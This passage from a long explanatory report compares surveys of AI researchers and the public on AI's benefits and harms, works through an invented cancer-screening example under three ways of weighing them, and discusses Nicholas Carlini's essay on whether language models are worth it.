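In the example, 36% of the staff hold this belief, against 10% of graduates, and all of them held it before their first day. An outsider who notices the difference may wrongly conclude that the staff have seen something alarming inside the company. Selection can also work the other way, since some frightened people refuse to join such a company and others, like Coxon, resign.

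Following the same people over time would help separate selection from an employer's influence. If people become calmer or more alarmed after changing jobs, the new job may be affecting their judgment, though they may also have learned something there. If they already held the same views before the move, selection is more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute already questions the same panel repeatedly, so it could check this if enough members move between universities and companies.

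People outside companies have interests as well. A safety researcher's grants depend on funders who think the danger is real. A critic of hype may have a book to sell, and the Princeton event began with talks based on Narayanan's and Mitchell's books. The fellowship that paid for Field's survey trains people in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety work, paid for the AI Impacts survey. None of this shows that a result is wrong, but it is a good reason to check how the team worded its questions and recruited participants, where a sponsor's outlook is most likely to have an effect.

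### Who counts as an expert?

Field and Narayanan both argue that expertise in AI doesn't guarantee knowledge of other subjects, but they use the argument for opposite purposes. Field quotes Yampolskiy's remark that a software developer "is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert", and concludes that sceptics who are good at machine learning may know little about AI safety. Narayanan says that AI researchers who predict the end of a profession usually have a shallow understanding of what the job involves. His example is Hinton, who said in 2016 that radiologists were about to become obsolete.

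According to Narayanan, the mistake typically starts with a benchmark that covers one small part of a job. Scores improve quickly, so the researcher extends the trend and forecasts that AI will take over the job in three years. The researcher hasn't considered the many other parts of the job that are easy for a person but need context and common sense. Narayanan thinks people in a profession usually have a much better idea of what AI can't do there.

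This is persuasive about radiology, but professionals can also misjudge whether machines will replace them. They have a strong interest in believing their work is too subtle for a machine, and they may not know how fast machines are improving. Outsiders sometimes judge a field's prospects well. At the same event in March 2025, Narayanan, who isn't a mathematician, said mathematics would probably be one of the fields where AI had a big impact in the near future.

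Every researcher's expertise has limits. Safety researchers have no special knowledge of labour markets, nor do economists of how models behave during testing. Many researchers in UCL's survey agreed that computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks, but estimating the harm from a single product takes several kinds of knowledge. With a sepsis alarm, for example, machine learning researchers can explain why a model trained on doctors' prescriptions looks more accurate than it is, nurses know what happens on a ward when most alarms are false, and statisticians can work out how many patients the alarm helps. Deciding how many false alarms to accept for one earlier diagnosis is partly a question of values, and patients have as much right to an opinion on that as anyone.

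Technical skill still matters, because someone who misunderstands how a system works will look for the wrong failures. But the evidence is mixed on whether skilled researchers worry more or less. In Field's survey, the most concerned people were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning ideas. Among Gates's interviewees, those who rejected the arguments for concern had published less influential work on average, and those at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments. Gates tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some could be due to chance. These results don't support dismissing either the worried or the sceptical as technically weak.

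Knowing the safety literature isn't proof of good judgment. Field measured whether people said they recognised terms such as "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Knowing the term well doesn't show that a person can predict what any system will do, and someone who has never heard of it may be good at finding dangerous faults in hospital software. Knowing a theory improves a person's judgment of risk only to the extent that the theory is right, which is part of what the experts disagree about.

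Testing predictions is a more direct way to find out who understands the risks of a product in daily use. A hospital can ask its doctors, its engineers and the vendor to predict how often a transcription program will make a dangerous error, and then check a sample of transcripts. After a few rounds, it would have a record of whose predictions to trust for that kind of program.

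## How researchers weigh promise against harm

Even if the hospital knew exactly how often its transcription program made dangerous errors, it would still have to decide whether the time saved was worth those errors. UCL asked respondents only whether the benefits or the risks were greater, and 87% said that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. Such answers don't show how large respondents think either is, so several research teams have asked about benefits and risks separately.

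### Two scales instead of one

For a doctoral dissertation, Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, emailed 29,655 authors of AI papers at American institutions in March and April 2022. About 8% of them, or 2,352 people, answered. They rated how likely AI was to bring about ten outcomes, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). Bao compared their averages with those of 2,700 American adults whom Bao, Krause and colleagues, in *Whose AI?*, had surveyed in early 2020:

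| Outcome | AI scientists | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Improve people's health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Help fight terrorism | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Reduce bias in human decisions | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Displace workers | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Worsen inequality | 4.5 | 4.3 |
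| Change what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The scientists rated the five benefits as much more likely than the public did, by 0.9 points on average. They rated the five risks as about equally likely, with an average difference of practically zero. The ratings measure likelihood but not severity. For example, a scientist and a cashier may both think that AI will displace workers, while only the cashier expects it to be a disaster.

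Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard later used a statistical method to group respondents who answered alike. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the resulting 2025 article classed 40.9% of the scientists as ambivalent (seeing high benefits and high risks), compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% were positive (high benefits, low risks), compared with 4.4% of the public, and 9.5% were sceptical (low benefits, high risks), compared with 25.3% of the public. Most of the others gave middling ratings.

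The sizes of these types depend heavily on the method. In the dissertation, which used the same survey of scientists, 21% were sceptical instead of 9.5%. But the difference between scientists and the public is much the same with either method. In the 2025 article, 61.5% of scientists and 25.6% of the public see high benefits (the ambivalent and positive types combined), compared with 64% and 29% in the dissertation. For high risks (the ambivalent and sceptical types combined), the figures are 50.4% and 46.5% in the article and 62% for both groups in the dissertation.

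Even scientists who viewed AI favourably were not content with the rules for it. Bao's most supportive group gave an average of 2.6 out of 5 to the statement that existing regulations for AI applications are sufficient, and the sceptical group gave 1.9. The sceptics were also the most politically liberal group, so some of the disagreement among scientists probably comes from their values rather than their knowledge of AI.

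The scientists answered two years after the public did, which seriously weakens the dissertation's comparison. Both groups answered before ChatGPT existed, when few Americans had knowingly used a general-purpose model. Trying one might have raised or lowered the public's rating of the benefits.

### How far the pattern holds

A more recent American comparison avoids the two-year gap. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences, conducted between August and October 2024. The two groups were again far apart on the benefits. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. For AI's effect on how people do their jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%.

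Most of the experts were probably men, as in other surveys of the field, and men are more optimistic about AI. This can't explain the whole gap between experts and the public, because 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men in the general public.

On harms, the two groups agreed only in part. These are the shares who were extremely or very concerned:

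- People getting inaccurate information from AI: 70% of experts and 66% of the public
- Bias in decisions made by AI: 55% of both
- Less connection between people: 37% of experts and 57% of the public
- Job loss: 25% of experts and 56% of the public

The experts were as worried as the public about AI giving wrong or unfair answers, but much less worried about it replacing people as workers or companions. People who build AI may reasonably expect to keep their jobs, and 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. But the experts were more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, at 62% compared with 33% of the public.

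In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) also found a clear difference over risk. They asked 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public to rate a selection of 71 scenarios, ranging from AI that creates many jobs to AI that sees humans as a threat. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts rated the benefits about 20 points higher than the public did and the risks about 15 points lower. With so few experts, chance could easily explain the 5-point difference between these gaps.

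The wording of the question may have contributed to the gap in risk scores. Brauner and colleagues' risk score comes from a question about risk "for yourself personally", and a professor of computer science may feel safe from dangers that he considers serious for other people. The team also asked about risk to society, but left those answers out of the analysis because they correlated so closely with the personal ones. But closely correlated answers can still differ in level. If every expert had rated the risk to society 15 points higher than the risk to themselves, the correlation would have been perfect.

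Practitioners were most pessimistic in a small survey from 2025. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) analysed answers from 76 people who work on AI and 212 who don't, most of them in Europe. Among practitioners, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 83% of non-practitioners. A third of practitioners (33%) were favourable about the long term, compared with 56% in Pew's survey. Both groups named the reliability of information as the area in which AI does most harm. They disagreed far more about where it does good, with 56% of non-practitioners and 21% of practitioners seeing no overall benefit in any of the areas listed.

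Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media and a website where people fill in each other's surveys, so the percentages are weak evidence about practitioners in general. Their public sample was also unusual, since 30% worked in technology. Both of their groups were less favourable than Pew's, which suggests that the recruitment, the place or the year affected the results, and not just something particular to AI researchers. The difference between the two groups is more informative than either figure, because both groups were recruited in the same way.

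Researchers see more benefit than the public does in all of these surveys. The UCL survey fits this pattern, since under 1% of its researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in an earlier survey. The pattern is less consistent for harms. Researchers and the public agree about false information and bias, but not about job loss in the United States, where Pew and Bao got different results from different questions, or about risk in general in Germany. The public samples all come from the United States, Britain and Germany, or mostly from Europe. None of the studies compared researchers in China or India with the public there, and all the answers predate the break-ins and mathematical discoveries of 2026.

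The public's low ratings may not be mistaken, because Pew's experts were mostly judging what AI will do for the country, and a country can gain while most of its people don't. A large majority of researchers in the UCL survey worried that some members of the public would benefit more than others. Americans also seem to worry less about missing AI's benefits than about depending on it. In a June 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 21% were extremely or very concerned that people would lose opportunities by being too reluctant to use AI, while 51% had the same level of concern that people would become less able to do things on their own. Ng and LeCun's argument that delay leads to deaths will not persuade someone who doubts that the benefits exist.

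### Three ways to reach a verdict

People can also agree on every benefit and harm and still disagree about whether to go ahead, if they weigh them differently. Brauner and colleagues estimated that benefit counted about 3.2 times as much as risk in experts' overall judgments, but only about twice as much in the public's. On those weights, about 3 extra points of benefit would offset 10 extra points of risk for an expert, while a member of the public would need about 5.

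The two ratings together accounted for 82% of the variation in the public's verdicts and 55% of the variation in the experts'. Some of the remainder is bound to be noise, but the experts may also have considered something that a simple balance of benefit and risk leaves out. Three ways of weighing come up repeatedly in debates about AI, and only the first is a simple balance:

- A net sum adds up the benefits, subtracts the harms and approves anything that comes out above zero.
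- A ceiling rules out some harms, or some chance of them, whatever the benefit. Aviation regulators treat catastrophic failures this way.
- A fairness test looks at who gains and who loses, and rejects a system that helps some people by making others worse off.

Consider an invented programme that screens a million women a year for breast cancer, which 8,000 of them have. Doctors read the scans, and the health service is thinking of giving the job to an AI model. One in ten of the cancers missed leads to a death that an earlier diagnosis would have prevented. The model learned from scans that included very few women from an ethnic minority who make up a tenth of the patients, and it is worse at reading theirs:

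| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed among the majority (of 7,200) | 1,800 | 1,320 |
| Cancers missed among the minority (of 800) | 200 | 280 |
| Resulting deaths among the majority | 180 | 132 |
| Resulting deaths among the minority | 20 | 28 |
| Total deaths | 200 | 160 |

There is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty update will make the model miss practically every cancer for six months before anyone notices. The model would normally have found 3,200 cancers in that time, so the fault would lead to 320 deaths.

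By the net sum, the health service should use the model. Leaving aside false alarms and money, the number of lives it saves in an average year is

200 − 160 − 0.01 × 320 ≈ 37

Now suppose the regulator requires that no single fault have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing over 100 people. The model fails because its risk is 100 times that limit. The doctors pass, even though they miss more cancers, because hundreds of people working separately don't all start making the same mistake on the same day. The model also fails the fairness test, because eight more women from the minority die each year than before.

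A supporter of the net sum will say that each refusal leads to 37 deaths a year. The best defence of the ceiling is that the 1% is a guess. If the true chance of a faulty update is above 12.5%, the model will, on average, kill more people than it saves, and nobody may find out until a faulty update happens. A ceiling is most useful where the worst case is very bad and its probability is poorly known, which is how Bengio sees the most advanced models. It is a crude rule for a machine with a long and well-documented record.

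The verdicts also suggest different repairs. Staff could run a set of scans with known answers through the model every week, so that a bad update would last a week at most and cause about 12 deaths. That would satisfy the ceiling but would not help the minority. If doctors kept reading the minority's scans, deaths would fall to 132 + 20, or 152, fewer than with either the doctors or the model alone. The fairness test suggests this improvement, and the net sum would also favour it, but someone who looked only at the totals of 200 and 160 would miss it.

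This arrangement would still fail a stricter version of the fairness test, because the two groups get unequal care: the model finds 82% of the majority's cancers, while the doctors find 75% of the minority's. The only immediate way to make care equal is to withhold the model from everyone, which would cause 48 more deaths a year without saving anyone. That is hard to defend unless it would push the manufacturer to collect the missing scans quickly.

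### Carlini's "I don't know"

Few researchers who build AI have publicly weighed its promise against its harms at any length. Nicholas Carlini, the security researcher who went to OpenAI's dinner about GPT-2, does so in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), which expands a keynote he gave at the Conference on Language Models.

Carlini works at Anthropic and tells readers to bear that in mind. He would profit if language models succeed, but says he would leave the company if he thought they did more harm than good. He answers the question in his title with "I don't know", although he sees a very good chance that the models will be extremely valuable. Someone who had concluded "no" would probably not have given the talk as an Anthropic employee, so his doubt is more telling than an outsider's.

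He uses all three ways of weighing promise against harm without naming them. He asks his audience whether their work is "net positive". He also considers who pays for electricity, which by most reports makes up less than 10% of a data centre's cost. A company can therefore offer twice the usual price with little effect on its total costs, but the people living nearby have to match that price, and some of their bills have more than doubled.

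Carlini would never restrict hammers, or the debugging tools that criminals use to attack software, but he accepts that nobody should enrich uranium in a garage. For now, language models seem to him more like hammers. To keep himself honest, he recommends writing down in advance what would change one's mind. For example, he might support releasing models openly as long as they can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon.

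He gives the benefits much less space than the harms and doesn't try to estimate them. He mostly cites Amodei's hopes that AI will eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan, and says that anyone who finds the risks fanciful should ask whether the benefits are too. That is fair, because a forecast that AI will cure cancer needs as much evidence as a forecast that it will help someone start a pandemic. People often demand proof of only one of them.

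Carlini also sees benefit and risk as growing together. In his March 2025 essay, he wrote that his optimism about the technology was "exactly inversely correlated" with his optimism about society, because a more capable model is more useful to everyone, including criminals and governments that spy on their citizens. That would put him among Bao's ambivalent scientists.

Carlini expected models to start finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison collected comments from maintainers of widely used programs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-written reports of security flaws had gone from worthless to good within about a month. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Each report lets someone repair a flaw, but an attacker with the same model could have found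 that flaw first.

### The same harms, a different balance

Unlike Carlini, Emily Bender sees no reasonable use for chatbots. Carlini still quotes her with approval on present harms, and partly accepts her advice not to connect a "random text generator" to anything that affects the physical world. They disagree mainly about what the models are good for, as researchers and the public do.

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) also challenge the claimed benefits of larger models, in a paper since published as *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2025). They dispute that greater scale improves performance and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They conclude that the race to build ever-larger systems is scientifically fragile and has undesirable consequences.

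Their argument implies that if a small model reads scans nearly as well as a large one, the large one's extra electricity and expense have to be justified by the small improvement in reading scans rather than by the whole value of screening. Carlini makes a related point when he repeats a report that the Chinese company Baidu took computer chips away from drug discovery to build a chatbot. The chatbot's net benefit is then its value minus the value of the drugs those researchers might have found.

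The case against large models is strongest for routine jobs. Their critics now have to count AI's solutions to famous open problems in mathematics as a benefit, but those solutions don't show that a hospital needs a large model to read a scan. Someone could, without contradiction, approve of the screening model, oppose the next giant data centre and share most of Carlini's worries.
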